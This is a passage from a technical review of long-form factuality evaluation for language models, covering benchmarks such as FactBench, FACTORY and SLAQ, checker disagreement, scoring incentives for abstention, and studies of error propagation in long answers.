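$K$ also depends on the pool of models used to set it. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found that changing the pool moved F1@K by more than 10 points for identical answers. The definition of recall varies too. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFastScore*, divide the total number of claims by $K$, whether or not the evidence supports them. For the long answer in the table above, this would raise F1@100 from 46.7% to 58.3%. Scores from two papers are comparable only if both used the same $K$ and the same formula.

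This recall does not measure coverage, whatever the value of $K$. An answer about the International Monetary Fund could earn full recall with 32 true claims about its buildings and never mention lending. Measuring coverage requires a list of what a good answer should contain, and *VeriFact* (2025) takes this approach by adding reference facts to the evaluation. Such lists are hard to write for open-ended requests. Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *FactBench* that nobody can list every fact relevant to a request for film recommendations.

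### Harder prompts: FactBench and FACTORY

LongFact's prompts came from a language model, and real users may ask different things. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues therefore took prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. They used language models to select prompts that called for verifiable answers and would interest other people. They then checked the chatbots' answers with their own method, VERIFY, which labels each claim as supported, unsupported or undecidable. For an answer with $V$ verifiable claims, of which $U$ are unsupported and $D$ undecidable, the hallucination score is

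$$H=\frac{U+0.5\,D}{\sqrt{V}}$$

FactBench contains the 1,000 prompts whose answers had the highest scores. The 532 prompts in its Hard tier came from conversations with the strongest models in the collection, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Dividing by the square root of the number of claims keeps the many true claims in a long answer from masking its errors, but it also favours prompts that draw long answers. For the same share of errors, an answer with 4 unsupported claims out of 16 scores 1, while one with 16 out of 64 scores 2.

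People did not check every prompt in LongFact or FactBench, and some are faulty. *FACTORY* (Chen, Li et al., 2025) cites a LongFact prompt about the role of the United States in the Treaty of Tordesillas, which Spain and Portugal signed in 1494, and another about a person too obscure for anyone to answer. In FactBench's Hard tier, 16% of prompts contain words such as "best" or "top" that call for an opinion. A model may score badly on such a prompt because no evidence could settle the matter, which makes the test look harder than it is.

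To build FACTORY, the researchers started with Wikipedia titles, retrieved related passages and had language models write questions about them. They discarded questions that the models judged unanswerable from the passages, then used a version of VeriScore to keep those on which Llama models scored below 60% precision. Finally, 39 annotators checked that each prompt asked for facts, made sense on its own, had an answer in reliable public sources, would not go out of date and did not invite unsafe content. They rejected or edited about 20% of the prompts, leaving 10,156. One prompt is about Benni McCarthy's early seasons as head coach of Cape Town City FC and the team's results in league and cup competitions.

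Annotators for FACTORY then checked 100 sentences from each of six models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. All six models could consult retrieved passages. Most had precision above 90% on LongFact. Precision was about 85% on FactBench's Hard tier, 75% on FACTORY and 60% on a harder subset of 421 FACTORY prompts. Answer lengths were similar across the prompt sets, so longer answers did not cause the drop.

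People checked the claims, so these figures don't depend on the accuracy of an automatic verifier. But the researchers chose the 421 prompts partly because Claude and GPT models did badly on them, then tested models from the same families, so some of the difficulty comes from how the prompts were selected. The prompts are still useful for comparing a model before and after training, since a model already above 90% on LongFact has little room to improve there.

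### When "unsupported" means "not found"

Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims from model answers against the search results for each claim. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42%. VeriScore's two-way labelling would count both the contradicted and the inconclusive claims as unsupported, even though more than 90% of them were inconclusive.

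Some of these claims were hard to look up. One said that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No search result mentioned the stuffed tigers and the era together, so the claim counted as unsupported. Others connected several facts, such as the claim that a victory "solidified" a fighter's reputation. A snippet can confirm the victory and the reputation without confirming that one strengthened the other. Claims in GPT-4's explanations of everyday questions averaged 12 words, against 7 for the biographical claims in FActScore, so such problems are likely to be more common outside biographies. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes a checker, FaStFact, that draws its evidence from longer passages of web documents because snippets are often insufficient.

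Checkers handle missing evidence differently. Factcheck-GPT relies on a language model's own knowledge when a search finds nothing, while VERIFY labels the claim undecidable and gives it no credit. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues had four checkers score answers to FactBench's Hard prompts, with these results for precision in percent:

| Checker | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
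|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 57.1 | 55.5 | 57.3 | 56.8 |
| SAFE | 67.4 | 64.7 | 65.8 | 64.8 |
| VERIFY | 75.7 | 73.8 | 70.1 | 68.6 |
| Factcheck-GPT | 87.4 | 84.1 | 82.8 | 83.8 |

GPT-4o's score varies by 30 points depending on the checker, while the four models differ by at most about 7 points under any one checker. Some of the variation arises because the checkers split answers into claims differently. Under VERIFY, the larger Llama model scores slightly below the smaller one even though fewer of its claims are unsupported. The larger model uses more subjective words, such as "solid" and "well-known", and VERIFY tends to label claims containing such words as undecidable.

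Fatahi Bayat and colleagues compared only the verification step by giving each checker the same human-labeled claims from 160 answers. Factcheck-GPT generally matched the most human labels on individual claims, but VERIFY's scores for whole answers correlated best with human scores. The better checker therefore depends on whether a researcher wants to find particular errors or compare answers.

### How often VeriScore is wrong

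Amatya and colleagues used VeriScore to compare several training methods, and also checked its verdicts against human labels. Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims without seeing the verdicts. VeriScore matched their consensus on 84% of the claims, while the two annotators agreed with each other on 78%. Where the annotators agreed, their label matched VeriScore's verdict for 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

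These errors lower a model's measured precision. Before any factuality training, the Llama model in the study had a VeriScore precision of 35% on biographies. If the audit's error rates held for all of its claims, the true figure would be about 57%. The audit was small, so this correction is rough, but it suggests that VeriScore's hallucination rates can be far too high. The bias also affects comparisons between models, because a model can raise its precision without becoming more truthful by replacing an obscure true claim with one that many websites repeat.

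The choice of evidence has a similarly large effect. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographical claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web results, precision fell by about 20 points for models that wrote long answers, and the ranking changed. The article passages supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. FActScore precision and VeriScore precision therefore measure different things, even for the same biography.

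Because VeriScore dropped SAFE's relevance test, it also gives full credit to true claims that don't answer the question. When Amatya and colleagues had a language model filter out irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general factual questions, again for models that wrote long answers. However, the filter was too strict. In the audit, it was correct for 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the real drop is probably smaller. These results support Song and colleagues' earlier complaint that relevance tests discard good claims, but they also confirm that without such a test, some off-topic claims get credit.

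Running VeriScore's extraction twice on the same answers gave identical lists of claims less than half the time. How researchers score answers with no claims can matter even more. One trained model often replied in a single word, and its precision on general questions was 10% when answers without claims scored zero, but 78% when Amatya and colleagues excluded them. A change of a few points after training is therefore weak evidence of a real change unless the researchers kept the evidence, settings and prompts the same and tested whether the difference could be due to chance.

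### The cost of checking every claim

Searching for each claim separately is slow. Rajendhran and colleagues calculate that VeriScore needs about 60 calls to models and search engines for a typical answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims: 14 to extract the claims, 23 to search and 23 to verify. This takes around 100 seconds. The version of VeriScore that uses commercial models is also expensive. Song and colleagues spent $1,038 checking 400 answers from GPT-4o, or about $2.60 each, and trained smaller open models to do the same work more cheaply.

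VeriFastScore reduces the model calls to one. It searches for each sentence instead of each claim, then gives all the results and the full answer to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which lists the claims and their labels together. Rajendhran and colleagues trained this model on VeriScore's output. VeriFastScore is 6.6 times faster than VeriScore overall, and the two methods' scores correlate at 0.80 for single answers and 0.94 for the average scores of whole models. It matches VeriScore less closely on individual claims, reproducing 66% with the same label, giving 18% the opposite label and missing 15%. These figures measure agreement with VeriScore, so a claim that both get wrong still counts as a success.

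Speed matters especially in online reinforcement learning, where every new answer needs a score during training. To speed up VeriScore for this use, Chen and colleagues kept its separate steps but ran many of them in parallel on a large group of processors, which cut the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds.

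## What probability and incentives predict about short and long answers

Simple probability and the rules for scoring answers predict a good deal about how factuality training should affect short and long answers. Some of these predictions follow from arithmetic alone, while others depend on assumptions about models that only experiments can check.

### Errors accumulate, but precision need not fall

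Suppose a model writes 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true. The chance that all 20 are true is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, while a short answer containing one such claim is right 95% of the time. But both answers have an expected factual precision of 95%, because factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that are true.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a theoretical paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the stricter standard and count any response with at least one falsehood as an error, which would make 64% of these 20-claim answers errors. They add that it would be natural to consider degrees of hallucination for requests such as biographies.

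The assumption of independence is doubtful, since a model that knows little about a person will probably get several facts about them wrong. Suppose claims are 99% likely to be true for the half of the subjects who are well known, and 91% likely for the half who are obscure. Average precision is still 95%, but about 48% of answers are now wholly correct. If the model instead confuses 5% of its subjects with other people, gets everything about them wrong and makes no other mistakes, 95% of answers are wholly correct. If every answer contains exactly one error, no answer is wholly correct. Precision is the same in all these cases, so it doesn't show how often a whole answer is free of errors.

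Early errors may also cause later ones. Suppose that after the first false claim, the chance that each later claim is true drops from 95% to 80%. The share of 20-claim answers that are wholly correct stays at 36%, because those answers contain no errors to trigger the drop. But expected precision falls as answers get longer, to about 92% for 10 claims and 90% for 20. Precision also falls with length if a model states its most certain facts first. If neither happens, a long answer should be as precise as a short one. Min and colleagues found more errors near the end of biographies, which fits either explanation. The difference matters for training, because preventing an early mistake would improve later claims only if the mistake was causing them to go wrong.

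### Why some claims are less certain than others

Even if the training text contains no errors, a model will be unsure of some facts. Kalai and colleagues show this by comparing writing with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can take this test if it counts a statement as valid whenever it gives that statement a probability above $1/|E|$, where $E$ is the set of plausible errors. Then

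$$\mathrm{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{test}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the chance that the model writes an error, $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{test}}$ is the share of test statements it misjudges, and $V$ is the set of valid statements. The miscalibration term $\delta$ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the cutoff and their total probability in the training distribution. Ordinary pre-training tends to make $\delta$ small. For birthdays, $|V|/|E|$ is small too, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that can't distinguish right dates from wrong ones will therefore often write wrong ones.

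Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the hallucination rate for facts that follow no pattern. After pre-training, the rate should be at least roughly the share of these facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about national capitals, which appear in the training data many times. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, had derived a similar bound for a simpler setting without prompts or abstention.

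The bound applies to calibrated pre-trained models, and later training can change how they behave. OpenAI's research summary, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. When writing a biography, a model can do this by leaving out the facts it is uncertain about.

### Which claims to include

Suppose a model has 20 candidate claims for a biography, five each at confidence 0.98, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40, and that these figures match the claims' chances of being true. It can write the 5, 10 or 15 claims it is most confident in, or all 20. The last two columns of the table show its score with 1 point added for each correct claim and either 1 or 4 points subtracted for each false one.

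| Claims written | Expected precision | Expected correct claims | Expected false claims | Net value, error costs 1 | Net value, error costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 4.9 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 94% | 9.4 | 0.6 | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| 15 | 86% | 12.9 | 2.1 | 10.8 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 74.5% | 14.9 | 5.1 | 9.8 | −5.5 |

The model can raise its precision from 74.5% to 98% by cutting its answer from 20 claims to 5, without learning anything. On average, the shorter answer contains five fewer false claims but also ten fewer correct ones.

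Whether this is a good trade depends on how much an error costs. Let a correct claim be worth $v$, a false one cost $c$, and an omitted one count for nothing. Including a claim with probability $p$ of being true then has an expected value of $vp-c(1-p)$, so it is worth including when

$$p>\frac{c}{v+c}$$

With $v=1$, raising the error penalty from 1 to 4 raises the threshold from 50% to 80% and shortens the best answer in the table from 15 claims to 10.

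Luo and colleagues derive the same threshold and show that if a model's estimate of $p$ is never off by more than $\epsilon$, its expected loss from these estimation errors is at most $(v+c)\epsilon$ per claim. For example, if a correct claim adds 1 point, an error subtracts 4, and the estimates are within 10 percentage points, the expected loss is at most half a point per claim. The loss is small because the model can decide wrongly only when $p is close to the threshold, where including and omitting the claim are worth nearly the same.

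This guarantee helps little if the model's confidence is badly wrong. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), models systematically overestimate their chance of being correct. If an overconfident model gave each of the 20 claims more than an 80% chance of being correct, it would write all of them even when the penalty for an error is 4, and the net value would be −5.5 instead of 7.0.

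A model's confidence in a fact may also change with the context. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, described a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, added a fact that ruled one of them out, and asked models to choose between the two names. One description fits both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi until it adds that the physicist did not formulate special relativity, which leaves Fermi. Over 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models. The models made many of these errors even though they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. Choosing between two names is very different from writing a biography, but the result undermines the assumption that a model's confidence in a fact is the same whatever the prompt.

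The formula also assumes that the value of each claim doesn't depend on the others. It's easy to give important claims a larger $v$ and dangerous errors a larger $c$, which gives each claim its own threshold. Dependence between claims is harder to handle. The claim missing from the biography of Mary I, about how she returned to the line of succession, is valuable mainly because the others make little sense without it. A model that judged each claim separately could omit it if it fell slightly below the threshold.

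### Opposite incentives

Many short-answer tests, like TriviaQA, measure only accuracy, so a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know" and the confidence threshold for answering is zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the correct answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* makes the same argument and adds that using language models as graders makes the problem worse.

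*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, the version published in *Nature*) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains more often and makes far fewer errors.

Scoring long answers by precision alone has the opposite effect, because any claim less certain than the average lowers the expected score. In the example with 20 candidates, a model therefore maximizes its expected score by writing only claims from the five at 0.98, and writing one gives the same expected score as writing all five.

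Suppose a model is 70% sure of a date of death. Accuracy-only training on short questions rewards it for giving the date, while precision-only training on biographies rewards it for leaving the date out if its other claims are more certain. If these behaviors carried over from one task to the other, training on short questions would make biographies longer and less precise, and training on biographies would make the model decline short questions it could often answer correctly.

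Credit for abstention can remove this conflict. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues propose adding an instruction to each question telling the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident. They use the same scoring as Wei and colleagues' alternative for SimpleQA, with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer, or 3 points when $t=0.75$. A biography score that subtracts three times as much for a false claim as it adds for a true one has the same 75% threshold. If developers used the same ratio in both formats, they would reward the same decision about the same fact, and training in one format should help in the other. So whether transfer helps or hurts may depend more on how developers score errors and omissions than on answer length.

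In practice, the conflict is probably less stark. Developers often add a bonus for supported claims to long-form rewards, and metrics such as F1@K also favour including more of them. Developers don't have to train for accuracy alone on short questions either. Kalai and colleagues plausibly argue that benchmark scores influence developers' choices of data, algorithms and models, but their proof about grading doesn't establish how strong that influence is. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its abstentions lower its accuracy score.

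The *Nature* paper tests how scoring affects whether a method for reducing hallucinations looks worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers were inconsistent. With the ordinary questions, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. When the questions stated how errors and abstentions would be scored, versions of the method improved every model's score at every penalty tested. At zero penalty, where the instructions forbade abstaining, the model chose the better of its two answers instead. The experiment shows that the scoring rule can determine whether a method looks worthwhile, but it doesn't measure how often developers have rejected one for this reason.

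### Whether models apply a threshold

All of this assumes that a model compares its confidence with a threshold, or can learn to. In the same experiment, the four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But without the consistency check, all four had negative scores when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

Smaller models may hardly respond to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short questions. When the stated threshold was 75%, adding a line telling the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by only 0.8 percentage points, so the models were responding to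 the wording and not to the penalty for an error.

Poor estimates of confidence don't fully explain this result. In another test, Moon showed each model a candidate answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked the model whether to give that answer or abstain. The average score was 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

Moon also tried applying the threshold outside the model, using labelled questions to convert the model's own judgement of whether its answer was correct into a probability. At a threshold of 75%, when the labelled questions came from TriviaQA and the test questions from PopQA, another set of short questions, this method did worse than adding the "I abstain" line. Confidence estimates calibrated on one set of short questions may therefore not work well even on another.

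Moon then trained one 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, to follow thresholds stated in the prompt. The model didn't consistently follow thresholds that were missing from its training data, and it stopped abstaining when Moon added one line to the prompt. After training on four thresholds instead of two, it answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but still failed a test that Moon had specified in advance.

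Moon's results are a reason to doubt that abstention learned on short questions will carry over to biographies, although Moon's models are small and the larger ones in the *Nature* paper at least changed their behaviour in the right direction. A short-question prompt can offer "I abstain" as a reply, but in a biography the model has to identify a doubtful claim and leave it out while continuing to write about the same person.

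### One score for many claims

If a model gives the wrong date for Einstein's birth and receives a reward of 0, the date is almost certainly the cause. If it writes a biography with 19 true claims and one false one, it receives a precision score of 95%, which doesn't identify the false claim. Working out which part of an answer is responsible for the reward is called the credit-assignment problem.

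GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Suppose a biography contains 19 true claims and one false one, so its precision is 95%. If the group's average precision is 80%, the biography scores above average, and training makes the false claim more likely along with the true ones. If the average is 97%, training makes the true claims less likely along with the false one.

Over many biographies, these effects partly average out. Versions that get a particular claim right score 5 points higher on average than versions that get it wrong, and training can in principle learn from this difference. But if each of the other 19 claims is independently true 80% of the time, their variation gives the precision score a standard deviation of about 9 points. It would take roughly 50 biographies of the same person, half with the claim right and half with it wrong, for the 5-point difference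 to reach two standard errors. This number grows in proportion to the number of other claims.

General habits should be easier to learn than individual facts because each habit affects many answers. Suppose a model often adds exact dates to biographies of obscure people, and most of these dates are wrong. Biographies with fewer such dates will tend to score higher, whoever they are about, so scoring whole answers can discourage the habit without identifying any particular error. If this reasoning is right, training on whole-answer scores will mainly change how much a model writes and what kinds of claims it makes. To confirm this, researchers would need to test whether the model also corrects particular facts.

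An all-or-nothing reward makes the credit-assignment problem worse. Luo and colleagues compare their method with one that gives a reward of 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. If each of 20 claims in a biography independently had an 80% chance of passing, only about 1% of biographies would earn the reward. In about nine out of ten groups of eight biographies, all eight would score 0, and the model would learn nothing from comparing them. However, outright contradictions are rare, and at the 2.8% rate that Song and colleagues found, about 57% of 20-claim answers would pass.

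Labels for smaller parts of an answer give more precise feedback. Luo and colleagues use VeriScore to label each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, according to the share of its claims that web evidence supports. They then have GPT-5 rewrite the final answer, removing or softening whatever came from the unreliable steps, and train the model on the result. In a sample of 1,000 answers, rewriting raised the average factuality score from 67.8% to 79.8%. Training on the rewritten answers teaches the model which content to keep, but because VeriScore often rejects true claims, as Amatya and colleagues found, the model may also learn to leave out facts that are hard to find online.

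## Asking for the same facts in short and long form

The arguments about thresholds and scoring rules mostly assume that a model is equally likely to get a fact right wherever it comes up. Researchers can check this without training anything by asking a model for the same facts once in separate short questions and once in a longer answer. If the model gets a date right in a short answer but wrong in a paragraph, missing knowledge can't be the cause, and training that improves short-form recall may not fix the error.

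### One combined question against five separate ones

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues built a test called SLAQ (Short-Long Form Alignment for Factual Question Answering) for this comparison. They took 600 Wikipedia articles from 15 categories, half heavily viewed and half rarely viewed. For each article, OpenAI's o3-mini-high wrote five short questions with one answer each, and a long question asking for all five facts. The researchers checked the resulting 3,000 short and 600 long questions by hand and found faults in 77. For the Punic Wars, the short questions ask when the first war took place, how long the wars lasted, which two powers fought, who the famous Carthaginian general was and what he crossed Italy with. The long question asks the model to discuss the Punic Wars by covering these five points in order.

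Sixteen open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma series, answered both versions. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded every fact against a reference answer. It agreed with a human annotator on 92% of the short answers and about 95% of the facts in long answers.

For fact $k$, let $S_k$ be 1 if the short answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $L_k$ be the same for the long answer. With $N$ facts, the two main scores are

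$$\mathrm{Align}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[S_k=L_k],\qquad \mathrm{Align}_{\pm}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(S_k+L_k-1)$$

Alignment is the share of facts that the model gets right in both formats or wrong in both, so two different wrong dates count as aligned. Signed alignment adds 1 for each fact that is right in both formats, subtracts 1 for each that is wrong in both, and adds nothing for a mismatch.

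Almost every model had an alignment of 73 to 78%. All but the two smallest models were more accurate on short questions than on long ones, and in most mismatches the short answer was right and the long one wrong. Signed alignment was negative for every model, ranging from −0.51 to −0.01. Signed alignment equals short-form accuracy plus long-form accuracy minus 1, so it is negative whenever the two accuracies average below 50%. The negative values show that the questions were hard for these models, but they don't measure consistency between formats. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues instead take them as a sign of systematic failure and call this their most critical finding.

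Some agreement between formats arises by chance, which also makes the narrow range of alignment scores less remarkable than it looks. If a model is right half the time in each format and its two answers are unrelated, they will match on 50% of facts. If it is right a quarter of the time, they will match on about 63%, mostly because both are wrong. The signed scores imply that the models' average accuracy ranged from about 25% to just under 50%, so an alignment of 75% reflects more real consistency in the strongest model than in the weakest. After allowing for chance, consistency probably does improve with accuracy, at least among these models, although Obaid ul Islam and colleagues conclude that it doesn't improve with scale.

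The grading also affects the gap between formats. If a long answer leaves out a requested fact, that fact counts as wrong, so long-form errors here include omissions as well as false statements. The prompts also differ slightly, since the short one names the article's topic before the question and the long one contains only the question.

The long question specifies which facts to include, so SLAQ measures how well models recall those facts within a longer answer, which is a different task from choosing what to write.

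### Question order and streaks

Within the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first requested fact to 30.1% for the fifth, or about 5 points per position. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggest that handling several requests at once increasingly strains the model. However, o3-mini-high set the order of the questions when it wrote them, and the paper doesn't mention shuffling. It may well have started with basic facts from the encyclopedia article and moved on to details, in which case the fifth question would be harder than the first regardless of position.

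The results give some reason to suspect this. Accuracy on the first fact in a long answer was 51.3%, while most models got between 30% and 50% of the short questions right overall. Adding four more requests is unlikely to make a question easier, so the first questions were probably easier to begin with. The paper reports neither of two possible checks. One is to compare short-form accuracy on the first, second and later questions, which needs no new answers. A better one is to rotate the order so that every fact appears in every place, which would take 3,000 long queries per model.

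Correct and incorrect answers also came in streaks. Accuracy rose from 30% when no correct answer came just before to 57% after four correct answers in a row. It fell from 45% when no error came just before to 24% after three errors in a row. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues describe this as momentum, in which successes reinforce each other and errors cascade.

The same pattern can appear even if no answer affects the next. Suppose a model gets 60% of facts right on half the topics and 20% on the other half, for an overall accuracy of 40%, and its answers within a topic are independent. After four correct answers in a row, the topic is almost certainly from the 60% group, and the chance that the next answer is right is about 60%. After three errors in a row, the chance is about 24%. These figures are close to the ones in the study, and SLAQ deliberately mixes popular and obscure topics. Researchers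 could isolate momentum by looking for streaks in the short answers, where the model's earlier replies aren't in its context. Any streaks there would have to come from differences between topics and questions.

### Comparing the components behind each answer

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also looked inside four small Qwen models to see whether the two formats use the same parts of the network. They switched off one component at a time by setting its output to zero, a method called zero-ablation. The components were attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which process the information at each position. The importance of component $c$ for answer token $t$ is the relative drop in the token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability:

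$$I(c,t)=1-\frac{z_{t,c}}{z_t}$$

Here $z_t$ is the token's logit in the intact network and $z_{t,c}$ is its logit with component $c$ switched off.

For each token, the researchers added components in order of importance until the set recovered at least 90% of the original logit. They then compared the sets for the short and long answers to the same question. Because the answers could differ in token count, they matched tokens between them to maximize total similarity.

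The comparison covered 240 facts, half answered correctly in both formats and half in only one. When both answers were right, they shared 31.6% of all the components used by either, against 27.2% when only one was right. A classifier that combined six similarity measures could tell the two groups apart with 76% accuracy according to the paper's results section, or 78% according to its abstract, compared with 50% for guessing. The most useful single measure was the similarity between the two formats' rankings of attention heads by importance.

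This result may reflect a difference in wording, which would be a simpler explanation than a difference in how models retrieve facts. Two correct answers usually contain the same key words, while a correct and an incorrect answer don't, and producing different words may itself require different components. Comparing cases where the model gives the same wrong answer in both formats would help separate these explanations. The classifier also needs both answers and the ablation results before it can make a prediction, so it is more useful for studying mismatches than for preventing them.

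### How precision falls as answers get longer

Accuracy also declines with length when the model chooses the facts itself. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to write about 183 people and 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, changing only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words.

The answers were scored with a new checker called BAFE (Bi-Level Atomic Fact Evaluation), which splits each answer into atomic claims and compares each claim with a Wikipedia page. If the page doesn't support a claim, BAFE rewrites the claim to make sense on its own and runs one Google search. On 786 claims from 18 biographies, BAFE's verdicts matched those of human annotators 89.3% of the time, compared with 84.5% for SAFE and 70.0% for FActScore. FActScore's figure is low partly because it uses only Wikipedia, while the annotators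 could search the whole internet. BAFE cost about 7 cents per answer and SAFE about 49.

Factual precision in the biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. These declines are small. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, about 89.5% of the claims in a long biography's extra 400 words are still supported, and the long version contains nearly five times as many supported claims as the short one. A reader who wants a full account may reasonably prefer the long version.

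Zhao and colleagues tested three possible causes of the decline: early errors could lead to later ones, a long preceding text could make accurate writing harder, or the model could run out of facts it knows well, which they call "facts exhaustion".

To test the effect of preceding text, they asked for biographies in two sections. The first covered the person's early life or personal life and varied in length, while the second covered their career and was always about 200 words. They scored only the career section. The amount of preceding text had almost no effect on its precision, which was 92.5% after about 100 words on early life and 92.3% after about 400. Precision was just as stable after sections on personal life.

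One experiment tested for exhaustion, in which a model runs out of facts it knows reliably, by comparing two ways of getting 800 words from GPT-4o about a person's early life and career. In one, it wrote a 400-word answer on each topic. In the other, it wrote two 400-word answers, each split evenly between the two topics. Precision was 86.0% for the single-topic answers and 88.3% for the mixed ones. Other pairs of topics gave similar differences, of up to 2.9 points. Every answer was about 400 words long, so length alone can't explain the result. Writing 400 words on one topic requires more facts about it, and the additional facts were less reliable.

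This is good but indirect evidence for the argument that models generate their most certain facts first. Zhao and colleagues couldn't observe which facts GPT-4o had learned, and a 400-word account of a little-known person's childhood requires more detail than a model would normally include. Their experiments on the causes also relied almost entirely on biographies written by GPT-4o.

### Whether one error causes the next

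In one of two tests for error propagation, Zhao and colleagues marked each claim in a biography as supported or unsupported and measured how strongly each claim's label correlated with those of later claims. For neighbouring claims, the correlation was about 0.1 in GPT-4o's biographies and 0.18 in those by Llama 3.1 8B. Beyond the next claim, it was close to zero. Their formula subtracts each biography's own error rate, so a model being more accurate about some people than others doesn't create a correlation, though it can in SLAQ's streaks. Even the small correlation between neighbouring claims may come from how the text was split into claims, since neighbours often come from the same sentence.

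Second, they inserted an error into the first sentence of each biography and had GPT-4o continue from there. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. The precision of the first sentence fell from 97.1% to 83.0%, but the precision of everything after it barely changed, from 90.8% to 91.2%. This is a direct causal test, but of a mild kind of error. A wrong birth date implies little about the rest of a person's life, so giving the wrong profession or confusing the person with someone else could cause far more errors later in the text.

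A language model that gives a wrong answer can make further errors when it justifies that answer. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three kinds of yes-or-no question that take several steps to solve, including whether a number is prime and whether a series of flights connects two cities. Over 95% of the time, the models answered "yes" or "no" immediately and then explained why. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime and gave 13 × 745 = 9677 as the reason, although in a separate session it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor. Across all three kinds of question, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false explanations as wrong when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 identified 87%.

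Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing. The percentages may somewhat overstate how well the models spot false claims, since every claim they checked was false and a model inclined to say "no" would do well. But the models also made far fewer mistakes when told to reason before answering, which supports the idea that committing to an answer too early was part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues expect snowballing in open-ended writing too, but they didn't test it there. It has less opportunity to occur in a biography, because most sentences don't have to justify the one before.

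Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that errors do spread through long answers, and that the problem gets worse as models grow. The study covers 11 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and a Claude model with web search labelled most of the claims. In biographies by Qwen3 4B, the share of unsupported claims started at about 57% and rose by 24 percentage points by the end. For Qwen3 32B, it started at 20% and rose by 22 points. The paper's title is based on the larger model's much greater increase relative to its starting point. In absolute terms the two increases were similar, and the larger model was more accurate at the end of a biography than the smaller one was at the start.

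Chakrabarti also found that an unsupported claim was more likely after another unsupported claim than after a supported one. To control for differences between topics, the analysis kept only answers containing both kinds of claim. In those answers, the ratio of the two probabilities was 1.08 for the smallest Qwen3 model and 1.71 for the 8-billion-parameter one. But large differences between topics remain, because an answer with only one error and an answer with only one correct claim both pass this filter. In the earlier example, with 60% accuracy on half the topics and 20% on the rest, the ratio would be about 1.33 even though the claims within each topic are independent.

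A further experiment intervened in the writing itself. As a model wrote, a larger model from the same family calculated its own probability for each candidate token. With $p_M$ for the writing model and $p_O$ for the larger one, their disagreement about token $x$ is $\delta(x)=\log p_M(x)-\log p_O(x)$. Wherever the two diverged strongly enough, Chakrabarti replaced the writing model's probabilities with

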